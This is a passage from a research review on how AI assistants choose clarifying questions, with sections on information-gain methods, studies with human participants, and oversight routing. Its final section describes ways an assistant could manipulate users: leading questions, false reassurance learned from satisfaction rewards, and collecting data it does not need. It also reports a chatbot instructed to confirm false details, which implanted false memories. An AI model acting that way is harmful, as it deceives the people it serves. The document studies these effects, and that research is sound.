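3. It works out which answer each program implies for each question. With code, a computer can run the programs to find out. In a guessing game, the model has to judge for itself.
4. It groups the programs by answer and asks the question that produces the most equal groups.
5. It adds the user's answer to the request and starts again.

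If all the solutions are equally likely and the user always answers truthfully, this question has the highest expected information gain. Questions with more than two possible answers can provide more information than yes-or-no questions. In the extreme case, the model could list every solution and ask which one the user wants, but the user would have to read them all.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on 15 animals, with ten questions per game and GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The true animal ranked higher among the model's guesses with this method than when the model was asked to write a question directly or to pick the best of five questions. The method also worked better treating all the sampled animals as equally likely than using the model's own probabilities, which were too high for some animals.

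In the programming tests, the model's questions were test cases, and the correct program answered them in place of a user. After four questions, the model wrote correct code more often if it had chosen them by this method. In both kinds of test, the advantage was smaller for more capable models.

### Why the least predictable answer can be a poor choice

Splitting the solutions evenly works only if each solution implies a definite answer. Otherwise, an answer can be hard to predict and still reveal nothing useful. For example, someone's favourite ice cream is hard to guess, but knowing it would hardly help an assistant recommend a film.

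*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by estimating how uncertain the answer to each question would be even if the hidden object were known. The system, which Rainforth also describes, samples varied guesses at the object, discards any that contradict earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions and estimates how likely each possible answer would be if each remaining guess were correct. The system uses these probabilities to score each question as BALD does in active learning, with guesses in place of models.

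Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a game in which the hidden person is a man born in the twentieth century, and the guesses include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley.

| Question | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty if the person were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
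| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

A rule that favors the least predictable answer would rate the question about metal almost as highly as the one about Europe. But the model can't predict most people's taste in metal even when it knows who they are, so the answer would rule out almost nobody. Subtracting the uncertainty that would remain requires no further calls to the model, because it uses the same probabilities.

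The main test used six language models and three categories (animals, celebrities and things), each with 100 hidden targets. The simulated user saw the target and one question at a time, but not the rest of the conversation. The table shows success rates averaged over all 18 combinations of model and category.

| How the system chose its questions | Success within 20 questions |
|---|---|
| The model wrote a question directly | 30% |
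| The model reasoned first, then wrote a question | 40% |
| The model picked from BED-LLM's candidate questions by its own judgement | 39% |
| Most even split of the guesses | 55% |
| Least predictable answer | 58% |
| BED-LLM | 71% |
| BED-LLM without checking guesses against earlier answers | 27% |

Checking guesses against earlier answers made the largest difference. Without this check, the model kept producing guesses that earlier answers had ruled out, and the system did slightly worse than a model with no selection method. Calculating the full information gain added 13 percentage points over choosing the question with the least predictable answer.

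Choudhury and colleagues also tried asking the model for the probability of each guess given each imagined answer, instead of the probability of each answer given each guess. The success rate fell to 42%. A model can estimate the chance of a "yes" more reliably than it can assign probabilities to every celebrity it might name. This matters for the value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues, which has the model restate its beliefs after each imagined reply. However, they mostly use short, fixed lists of possibilities, which should make this step easier.

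In a second test, the hidden object was a paragraph describing a person's taste in films. The system asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those of a model that wrote its questions directly, but the improvement was smaller than in 20 Questions. Choosing the question whose answer was least predictable did not improve the scores.

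### Weighing the stakes against the burden of asking

A wrong guess in 20 Questions costs the same whatever the hidden object is. Dong and colleagues used four tasks in which mistakes or missing details matter to different degrees:

- **Guessing an animal** from a list of 100.
- **Diagnosing a disease** from a list of 15, starting from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient, for ten times the reward.
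- **Recommending a flight** from three options, after seeing the traveller's choices in five earlier rounds. Each flight has eight features, such as price and number of stops.
- **Shopping online** after the researchers had removed details such as size or colour from the request.

The researchers compared value of information with four alternatives: asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold, letting the model decide when to stop asking, and asking nothing. Value of information matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the number of questions and the threshold separately for each task and cost.

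On a mixture of the animal and disease tasks, the highest-scoring alternative for Gemini 2.5 Flash changed with the penalty for asking a question.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | Ask five questions | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 |
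| 0.20 | −0.96 | Ask nothing | 0 |

No single threshold works well for every penalty on asking questions, so developers who use a threshold must retune it whenever the task or penalty changes. The value-of-information method adjusts automatically, but someone still has to set the penalty for a question in the same units as the reward. The method also did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties. The researchers wrote the candidate questions in advance, so the tests measure how well the method decides when to ask and which listed question to choose, but not how well a model writes questions.

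KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), also uses a confidence threshold to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several next actions and assigns each a probability. The robot keeps every action whose probability is above the threshold, and asks a person if more than one remains. The designers set the threshold using example tasks, so that the right action nearly always stays on the list. This limits how often the robot makes a mistake without asking, but it doesn't account for how much harm each mistake would do.

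### Battleship with human players for comparison

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people in a version of Battleship. A captain tries to sink hidden ships on a grid of 64 squares with at most 40 shots, and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had the models play captain on the same boards.

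Their method samples boards that fit what the captain has seen so far. It turns each candidate question into a short computer program and runs it on every sampled board, so the language model doesn't have to judge the answers. The method also assumes that the partner gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$. If a share $p$ of the boards implies a "yes", the question's expected information gain is

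$$h\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-h(\varepsilon)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. With an error rate of 10%, even a perfectly balanced question gains only 0.53 bits. After each answer, the method multiplies the weight of every board that fits it by 0.9 and that of every other board by 0.1. A wrong answer therefore makes the true board less likely but doesn't rule it out.

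Grand and colleagues added three rules to the language models. Under the first, the model asks the question with the highest information gain. Under the second, it fires at the square most likely to contain a ship. Under the third, it asks a question instead of firing if 95% of the expected chance of a hit after the question is higher than the chance of a hit now. For example, if the best shot has a 40% chance of hitting and a question should raise this to 50%, the model asks, because $0.95\times0.50=0.475$ is more than 0.40.

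Each game received a score from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missed ships and wasted shots. On their own, much more informative questions raised the scores of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o by less than 0.03, apparently because these weaker models could not turn good answers into good shots. With all three rules, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78. Both models then beat people in more than 80% of comparisons on the same boards, and beat GPT-5 playing without the rules in 67%.

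GPT-5 scored 0.72 on its own and gained little from better questions or better shots. Like the human players, it asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later, while the weaker models used nearly all 15, mostly at the start. Without the question rule, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's had no expected information gain. People rarely asked such questions, but theirs gained only 0.35 bits on average, about two-thirds of the maximum.

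### When information leads to success

More informative questions often accompany better play. In *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), models identified hidden objects by asking free-form questions, with no list of candidates. Across 858 games, a one-standard-deviation increase in information gain was associated with games 43% shorter, roughly 11 questions instead of 20. This is a correlation, and a model that asks better questions may also be better at guessing. But Hutson and colleagues also found that weaker models matched GPT-4o when required to vary their questions, which suggests that the questions themselves contribute.

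*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) tested whether models ask better questions if they write out their reasoning first. The models had up to 30 turns to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities. With the list of cities hidden, Qwen3-8B won 8% of its games without reasoning and 94% with reasoning. With the list visible, it won 77% without reasoning and 100% with reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B did well even without reasoning, winning 81% of its games with the list hidden.

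The information measure suggests that Qwen3-8B had more trouble using the answers than asking the questions. Identifying one of 40 cities takes 5.32 bits, and without reasoning, the model's questions gained 4.95 bits on average. That would typically leave only one or two cities, yet the model rarely named the right one. It failed to use the answers in Battleship as well.

Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the reasoning models considered before choosing one. With the list hidden, the models picked the most informative of these questions on only 19–25% of turns. This figure probably understates how well they chose. With the list visible, the best questions they considered gained between 1.1 and 1.4 bits on average, but a yes-or-no question has an expected gain of at most 1 bit. The measure must therefore depend on the actual answer, so an unlikely guess that happens to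 be right counts as the best question, even though it was sensible not to ask it.

### Training a model to ask

Calculating the value of every question takes many calls to a language model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model to ask good questions directly. It works alongside a customer-service agent that uses software tools to handle retail orders and airline bookings. Each time the agent uses a tool, the small model can ask the user a question or stay silent.

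During training, the researchers know the user's true goal, $g$, and can check whether a question and its answer make that goal more probable. The reward is

$$R=\frac1L\log P(g\mid x,q,y)-\frac1L\log P(g\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $q$ the question, $y$ the answer, and $L$ the length of the written goal in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. For example, an exchange that raises the typical probability of each token from 0.30 to 0.36 earns about 0.18. Silence earns zero, and a distracting question can earn less than that. The training program samples several questions for the same situation and makes the better ones more likely in future.

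If the simulated user revealed the goal in reply to any vague question, the model could earn high rewards without learning what to ask. Deng and colleagues therefore had the simulated user give task information only in response to specific, relevant questions.

The model was trained on retail tasks and tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

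| How the model learned to ask | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| No training | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Reward for questions that another model judged to be good | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Reward for the goal's probability after the answer | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Reward for the increase in the goal's probability | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

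Across five different agents, the trained model raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. That amounts to between one and two more retail tasks and between two and three more airline tasks, so the gain is modest and the test is small. The agent's own ability often limited success. Even when Deng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the complete goal at the start, it succeeded on only 18% of tasks, almost the same as with the trained model's questions.

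In another test, the researchers made the model ask questions up to a set limit. The success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% at moderate limits, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased further. They think the extra questions filled the conversation with material that distracted the agent. The formulas for value of information assume that an agent can ignore a useless answer without performing worse, which may not be true of a language model.

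In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model by rewarding questions that draw out information missing from the request, such as a user's expert knowledge or detailed requirements. The model did 18% better than OpenAI's o3-mini on automatic measures. Human judges, who did not answer the questions themselves, also preferred its questions and the outlines it wrote from the answers.

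### What models consider worth asking about

An open-ended interview may have no hidden object to identify and no decision to improve. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer might provide 1 bit of information, but only the first is likely to matter. If the recruiter uses a language model to decide what to ask, the model's assessment of what is worth knowing replaces a formula.

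De Lima and Yang gave 11 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a short argument and an aim, and measured the probability that each model would say the argument was worth pursuing. The models agreed only weakly, with most correlations between pairs of models from 0.2 to 0.6. For example, for a point about multi-party systems in a discussion of collectivism, the probability was close to 1 in three models and close to 0 in three Qwen models.

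These differences added up over a simulated 100-step interview, in which each model repeatedly chose from seven points. One model covered 23 topics on average and another 45. A coin toss decided whether the simulated person confirmed each point, so the experiment measures what the models chose to pursue, not how much they would learn from a real person.

The models also didn't reliably avoid repetition. When Qwen2.5-14B was told that repeated information was less valuable, its score for a point very similar to one already confirmed fell from 0.82 to 0.26 after it saw the earlier answers. Without that instruction, the score barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89. Two smaller models didn't lower their scores for repeated points even with the instruction. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will stop asking about something just because the answer is already in the conversation.

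### How much the simulations can prove

The strongest questioner in these tests was GPT-5, from 2025, and most of the others were older or smaller. Models available in late 2026 are more capable, and the results give conflicting hints about how much selection would help them. Kobalczyk and colleagues found smaller gains with stronger models, and GPT-5 gained little in Battleship. But BED-LLM raised GPT-4o's success rate by an average of 40 percentage points, slightly more than it raised the weaker GPT-4o-mini's. Deng and colleagues also found their largest gain with DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the strongest agents they tested.

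The simulated user is often the same model as the questioner, or a similar one, so the questioner is likely to predict its answers unusually accurately. In the weather simulations, the forecasters' model likewise matched the simulated atmosphere. Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM with a different language model answering the questions, and it kept its advantage. But two language models trained on much the same text may still answer more alike than a model and a person would.

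Simulated users also make different mistakes from people. In Battleship, people answered 92.5% of questions correctly, while the accuracy of 15 language models on the same questions ranged from 52.5% to 92.8%. The models had particular trouble with questions that depended on the earlier conversation, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?", where "it" meant a ship the players had just discussed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73% on simple questions to 60% on these, while people did about equally well on both. A system that trains with such a user might learn to avoid follow-up questions that a person could easily answer.

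Most of the methods assume that the simulated user tries to answer truthfully. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a person may make a mistake or say "I don't know", but they leave both out of their model. Under their rule, a single wrong answer permanently removes the true solution from consideration, whereas the Battleship method only lowers its weight. None of the simulated users grows tired or annoyed, so the researchers choose how much each question counts against the system.

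The true answer can also be missing from the system's list of possibilities. Several tests rule this out. Dong and colleagues supplied the lists of animals and diseases, and the rules of Battleship determine which boards are possible. BED-LLM had to come up with its own guesses, so its results include some failures of this kind. Depending on the language model, it identified 63–95% of the animals but only 26–64% of the things. "Things" is a much broader category, so the model probably left out the right answer more often, though the objects may also have been harder to describe.

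In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) simulate users with hidden profiles that a language model wrote from people's film ratings. They remove one fact at a time from a profile, starting with the most specific, and train a model to ask the question that would restore it. The model learns to ask broad questions first, such as which genres someone likes, and then ask about particular directors. The simulated user looks up each answer in the profile and says "I don't know" if it isn't there, which the researchers take to mean that the person has no preference. But a real person might have a strong preference that their ratings don't reveal, or form one while thinking about the question.

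## Studies with real people and records of assistants in use

People may check an answer less carefully because the assistant asked a sensible question first. Effects like this show up only in experiments with people or in records of real use.

### Less checking after a clarifying question

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people an assistant for everyday decisions. Each participant completed three of six scenarios: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, visiting New York, renting a flat, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Every scenario had three parts, each combining a stated requirement with a preference the assistant didn't yet know. For the lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the unknown preference was whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it.

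Half the participants answered two clarifying questions, about two of the three parts, before they saw a recommendation, and the other half saw a recommendation straight away. The researchers had prepared all the paragraphs in advance. The recommendations always followed the preferences participants gave, and any preference the assistant hadn't asked about was chosen at random.

Each participant saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that the participant could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. For participants who answered questions, one error was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. Participants accepted each recommendation or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and explained why.

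| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a recommendation with an error | 39% | 52% |
| Error in a part the assistant had asked about | – | 60% |
| Error in the part it had not asked about | – | 43% |

As intended, participants who answered the questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, and asked for fewer changes based on taste. But they were also more likely to accept recommendations, whether correct or flawed. People accepted correct recommendations more often than flawed ones by 22 percentage points without the questions and 24 with them, so the questions hardly changed how well people told the two apart.

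Most of the extra errors that participants accepted were in parts the assistant had asked about. Participants pointed out 37% of the errors in the part it hadn't asked about, but 23% of those in the parts it had. Zheng and colleagues suggest that discussing a topic makes it feel settled, or that a paragraph looks right when it follows the reader's own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants' answers always shaped the recommendation.

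The formulas for value of information leave out this drop in checking. Participants left the flawed paragraph unchanged 57% of the time without questions and 72% of the time after a question about that part, though the study didn't test this difference. Suppose the same happened with travel bookings, one booking in ten broke a stated requirement, and each accepted error caused a loss of 100 units. Asking the question would then add $0.1\times0.15\times100=1.5$ units to the expected loss. That is small compared with the date question's value of 10 in the original booking example, but three times the seat question's value of 0.5.

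The decisions in the experiment had no real consequences, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money. But participants could find every error by comparing the recommendation with a list of requirements on the screen, and people may miss other kinds of mistakes even more often. In a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement and only one found a factual error.

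### Interviews that draw out preferences

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about one of three topics: which articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the group, the model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. Other groups wrote a description of their preferences or labelled existing articles. GPT-4 then used what each person had provided to predict their verdicts on new cases. In all, 388 people took part.

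Interviews led to better predictions than written descriptions in most comparisons, and people generally found them no more mentally demanding. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than descriptions on all three subjects, although the moral reasoning groups were too small to establish the difference. For reading tastes, interviews also led to better predictions than one group's labels of randomly drawn articles, especially when the questions were open. But open questions differ from article labels in form as well as in how they are chosen, and no group answered open or yes-or-no questions from a fixed or random list. GPT-4 also chose its questions without calculating their information gain. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn useful things by interviewing people, but not how much of the benefit came from choosing good questions.

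It also shows that people overestimate how well they have described their own preferences. People who described their reading tastes in writing rated their coverage at an average of 5.3 out of 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Interviews can help by presenting cases people hadn't thought of, and participants reported that this happened more with bread and email addresses than with articles.

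Such reports can't show whether a question uncovered a preference or helped create one. Li and colleagues found no sign that the interviews had shifted people's verdicts, but they compared group averages, which would miss shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out. When they repeated the tests with simulated users, the methods that had done best with people also tended to do best for articles and email addresses, but not for moral reasoning.

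People may need more help when they don't know which details matter, as with medical symptoms. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people to discuss a health question of their own with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version trained to ask for relevant context. The order was random, and participants didn't know which system was which. They preferred the context-seeking version for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its answers and how efficiently it gave useful information. In earlier interviews, people valued the questions even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

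This experiment measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether the advice was correct or improved anyone's health. Satisfaction alone is weak evidence of a better answer, because it also rose in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues even though both groups received the same number of errors. The system that asked questions also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, which may be partly why people preferred it.

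### Tired, inconsistent and unable to answer

Some kinds of question take far more effort to answer than others. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave, including how fast it should move and how close it should come. Each participant watched videos of the robot and tried three ways of giving their preferences. A questionnaire took just over four minutes on average, and free comments took just over six. The third method required 153 comparisons between pairs of settings. The researchers stopped it after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, when participants had completed about 41 comparisons. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

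Participants found free comments less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although they took longer. A language model derived rules from the comments, and occupational therapists judged that these rules were safe and matched the participants' preferences. A few spoken remarks can replace dozens of comparisons, so query efficiency depends on what counts as a query. The study didn't test how much work the comparisons would have taken if a program had chosen only the most informative pairs.

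Shankar and colleagues also point out that preferences may not fit a simple model. Someone might prefer fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislike a fast, silent robot because it could startle them. A utility function that adds up a separate weight for each feature can't represent this, however many questions the system asks.

The values people state may also reveal little about what they choose. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) used data from 1,396 people who had stated how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 language models. Their stated priorities matched how they perceived the responses but revealed little about which concrete features they rewarded in their ratings. Information about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points,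 whereas a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11.

An assistant may therefore learn more by showing a person two responses than by asking whether they value helpfulness. But it would need many such choices. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, which was too little data to estimate their individual tastes well. People may also disagree with a system's description of them even when it predicts their choices well. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment that checks this separately by asking participants to judge the profile a model has inferred from their choices, as well as its predictions of new ones.

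Sometimes a person has no good answer to give. In a small pilot for *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), ten people chose between research directions. They could abstain if the options were unclear or they lacked the context or expertise to judge, and they did so in 13 of 108 responses. Without that option, the data would have included guesses that looked like preferences.

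### Which judgements to send to people

Many oversight requests ask a person to judge whether something is correct. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a simple rule for choosing these requests, sending people the cases where the AI is least confident. An AI checker searched the web and judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, 50 times each. Its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that agreed with the most common one. People recruited online judged the same sentences, and the researchers compared all the verdicts with labels from high-quality raters.

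The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority verdict of several people was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those cases:

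$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3-60.5)\approx1.6\text{ percentage points}$$

By the same calculation, sending people 280 random sentences instead would have lost about 1 point, because people were less accurate overall. Whether human judgement helped therefore depended on which sentences people were sent. Even with selection, people would need about 60 hours to judge the 280 sentences, for a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts, at the averages for the whole set of about 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour.

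The way the system presented a case also affected accuracy. When people could see the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. This evidence helped people when the AI was right and didn't make them less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict led people to repeat its mistakes. Some of the rise may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

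Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on other data. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar rules on questions about expert knowledge, long documents, facts and deception. Sending cases to people according to confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

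There was room for a larger gain, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. But the AI's confidence didn't identify those questions. On the deception tests, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people answered only 28.4% correctly, compared with the AI's 37.7%. A human judgement adds most where the AI is likely to be wrong and the person is likely to be right, so a system needs to estimate both likelihoods. The participants were members of the public, and Xu and colleagues note that experts could produce a very different result.

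### How often a coding agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

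| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
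| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some interruptions that supplied missing context may have come when the agent should have asked a question. The records can't show how many, because a user may supply a fact that the agent had no reason to suspect was missing. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons, since privacy rules prevented staff from reading the sessions. The company acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

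Many requests for approval come from a product's permission rules rather than the model's uncertainty. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the product requires permission to run commands, edit files, or read files outside its starting folder. These rules apply however sure the model is, so a count of approvals measures the product's settings as well as the model's judgement.

Users turn these requests off more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

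The records can't show whether users read a command carefully before approving it or approved it by habit. To tell the difference, a developer could insert some harmless requests that users ought to refuse, much as Zheng and colleagues planted errors in their recommendations.

Research on other coding tools suggests that users often decide what they want as they go. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers rarely specified a task fully at the start, and they refined their requests along the way. If an assistant asks a question at the start of such a session, the user may not have an answer yet.

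*SWE-chat* (2026), another collection of real coding sessions, distinguishes three kinds of users. The most common kind kept a stable goal and corrected details. A second kind made vague requests and left decisions to the agent, and a third changed their goals partway through. A question that is useful to one of these users could annoy another, because someone who has deliberately left a decision to the agent may not want to be asked about it.

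### Whether the agent asks the right question

The number of questions an assistant asks can be a poor measure of how useful they are. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) draws on detailed logs from one project in which a coding agent worked with a person to speed up programs for graphics chips. The agent asked 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current result or stop. But every large improvement followed a question from the person, rather than a message that supplied missing information. These questions either directed the agent to another part of the system or challenged its claim to have reached a limit.

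This agent often asked its user questions, but those questions didn't lead to the main gains. Its list of possibilities apparently left out the changes that mattered most, so a value-of-information calculation over that list would have missed them too. A single project can't show how common this problem is.

Benchmarks can measure question quality more directly, because researchers decide in advance which questions each task requires. *CONTRA* (2026) compares several methods on coding tasks, with a limit of five questions. Methods that let the model decide whether to ask often missed necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, which asks when sampled programs behave differently from one another, asked many unnecessary ones. The paper's own method, which filters out unnecessary questions, achieved the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones with all four agents tested.

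Usage logs have no such answer key. In *SWE-chat*, a language model read the transcripts and rated most sessions as largely successful. But if an agent guesses wrong and the user doesn't notice, the transcript may contain no sign that the agent should have asked a question.

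## Experiments on manipulation through questions and feedback

An assistant that chooses its own questions could manipulate a traveller in at least four ways. It could word a question to get a particular answer. If developers reward it for satisfied customers, it could learn which travellers are easily pleased by false reassurance. It could collect personal details that the booking doesn't need. It could also avoid asking about the budget when the answer would probably rule out the flight it is about to book.

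Experiments on leading questions and on collecting personal data used real people, while the main experiment on learning from approval used simulated users. In nearly all these studies, the researchers either wrote the questions or examined the system's replies. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about systems that choose questions for their information gain.

### Questions that change what people remember

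It is hard to detect whether a question has changed someone's preferences, because there is usually no record of what they wanted before it. Researchers can detect changes in memory more easily by comparing what people remember with a recording. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and later tested their memory of it.

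Before the test, three-quarters of the participants answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a camera at the spot "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. One group answered in a written survey, another through a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third through a chatbot based on GPT-4, which the researchers had told to confirm and elaborate on answers that matched the false details. The table gives the average share of the five false details that participants reported remembering.

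| Before the memory test | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed false details | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions alone doubled the number of false memories, and a scripted chatbot did not have a significantly larger effect than a survey. A chatbot that also confirmed participants' answers added another 10 percentage points. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. The gap between the group with the confirming chatbot and the group without questions narrowed from 26 points to 16 after a week, because the group without questions also developed more false memories. The memory test may have caused part of that increase, since its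 questions mentioned the false details.

An assistant could make the same mistake without intending to mislead. If it has guessed that a traveller is visiting a client and asks "How close to the client's office should the hotel be?", the question presents the guess as a fact. The experiment shows how much harm such questions can do, but not how often a system would write them, because the researchers designed these five to mislead.

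Good questions can also help preserve a memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, some witnesses to a mock event gave an early account to a carefully managed chatbot or a human interviewer. A week later, they remembered the event more accurately and in more detail than witnesses who had given no early account.

The form of a question probably affects the answer. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, a study of interviews with children, draws on earlier research in which open requests such as "Tell me what happened" prompted free recall, while closed questions risked suggesting an answer. Many methods for selecting questions use closed, yes-or-no questions because their information gain is easy to calculate. These methods may therefore favour a form that is more likely to influence the answer.

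False details can also distort memory when they appear outside a question. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports a 180-person experiment, by several of the same researchers, in which subtle misinformation in a chatbot's conversation increased false memories.

### Wording and stated preferences

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of how wording affects preferences. The researchers taught people a game in which a vehicle gains or loses points as it crosses a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. A path might, for example, collect a coin straight away or bring the vehicle closer to a much larger reward. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers could separate the effect of the question from differences in people's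 goals.

One group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording shifted answers towards the path that had earned more points so far. The shift was statistically significant but small, and each group had only nine people. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

In a version of the game that involved chance, ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this wording to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had earned. Its only significant effect was to make people's answers depend more on the quality of the decisions. Designers therefore can't assume that a question influences people only as they intended.

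Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this influence as useful, because answers are more informative when they follow the program's model of how people answer. In most of the experiments, changing the question helped the program learn the game's true scoring. A person who understood this purpose might well approve of the influence, and then it wouldn't be manipulation. But the same technique could make people's answers fit a mistaken model, so a good fit doesn't prove that the system understands them.

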